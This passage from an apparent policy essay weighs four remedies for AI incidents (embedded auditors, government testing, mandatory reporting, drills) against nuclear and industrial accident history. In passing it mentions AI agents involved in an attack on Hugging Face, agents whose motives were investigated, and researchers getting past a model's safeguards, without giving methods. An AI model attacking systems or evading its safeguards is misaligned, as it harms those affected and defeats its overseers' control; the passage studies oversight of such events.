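Four remedies come up repeatedly: placing evaluators inside AI companies, having governments test models, requiring companies to report incidents, and running drills. Each addresses only some of the causes.

| Remedy | Causes it addresses | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | The developer has the records; its staff have got used to warnings | Slow laws |
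| Government testing | Officials depend on the developer's account; agencies lack expertise | Events inside a developer's own research |
| Mandatory reporting | The developer tells others late | Incidents that the developer hasn't noticed |
| Drills | Nobody knows who is in charge; staff misread an unfamiliar event | Officials' lack of access to records |

Wasil and colleagues want auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants. The auditors would attend meetings and regularly interview staff. An outsider may notice what insiders no longer see, as the person who arrived late at Three Mile Island did. The best evidence of this from AI is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which challenged OpenAI's account of its agents' motives. But that investigation came only after the attack and stayed within limits that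 OpenAI set.

Inspection has a mixed history in other industries. Perrow recalls that American safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before an accident there sent about 100 people to hospital. The inspectors then returned, decided that the accident had been waiting to happen, and fined the company. Inspectors who spend years at one AI developer could also pick up the habits that Vaughan found at NASA, which is an argument for rotating them between developers.

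Government testing gives officials their own knowledge of a model, but it doesn't rule out surprises. According to Anthropic, government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet Amazon's researchers soon found a way past them. Pre-release tests also miss models that stay in the laboratory, such as the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Mandatory reporting would have shortened part of the delay in the Medicare case, but it can fail when the regulator is unable to analyse the reports. Around 1980, American power companies were sending the nuclear regulator about 2,000 legally required reports a year, and Perrow found that the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them.

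Warnings also got lost inside companies. In September 1977 operators at a nuclear plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling water too early, a mistake that operators at Three Mile Island would repeat. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with the same equipment. The memo moved slowly between departments until a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at a water cooler. The manager said there was no problem and hurried off, leaving the colleague unsure which of two problems he meant. The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island, 19 months after the memo. Everyone had reported correctly, but nobody with the authority to warn the plants had treated the matter as urgent. A reporting law for AI would therefore need analysts as well as deadlines, and CISA is short of experienced people. A cheaper start would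 be the telephone hotline that Wasil and colleagues propose, staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

Drills mainly address escalation. Wasil and colleagues recommend them without testing whether they work, and note that the US government's preparedness report for 2023 listed exercises among the country's significant gaps. It is uncertain whether practice helps with an event that nobody imagined. According to High Reliability Theory, a rival to Perrow's theory, training, learning from experience and a concern for safety at every level can make risky systems dependable. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons, and Perrow's explained them better. Organisations often failed to learn from their mistakes because they were protecting their own interests.

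The wrong kind of practice can do harm. The operators at Three Mile Island and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado both did what their training had taught them. A useful drill for an AI company would include an alarm whose obvious explanation is wrong, and would make staff decide, before anyone tells them the cause, whether to halt a test.

None of the four remedies makes an AI model easier to explain. Where people could not fully understand a dangerous system, Perrow recommended redesigning it with simpler connections and more slack, and scaling it back or abandoning it if it remained too dangerous. Genus and Stirling describe similar advice from Collingridge, to choose technologies whose mistakes people can correct and to keep alternatives available. For AI agents, this could mean letting fewer of them share a server, giving each test its own credentials, and keeping a second company's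 model ready in case the first has to be switched off. These measures would limit the damage even if nobody worked out why an agent had misbehaved, but they would also make research slower and more expensive. Perrow mentions that Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and more tolerant of mistakes than American ones, but far less efficient.
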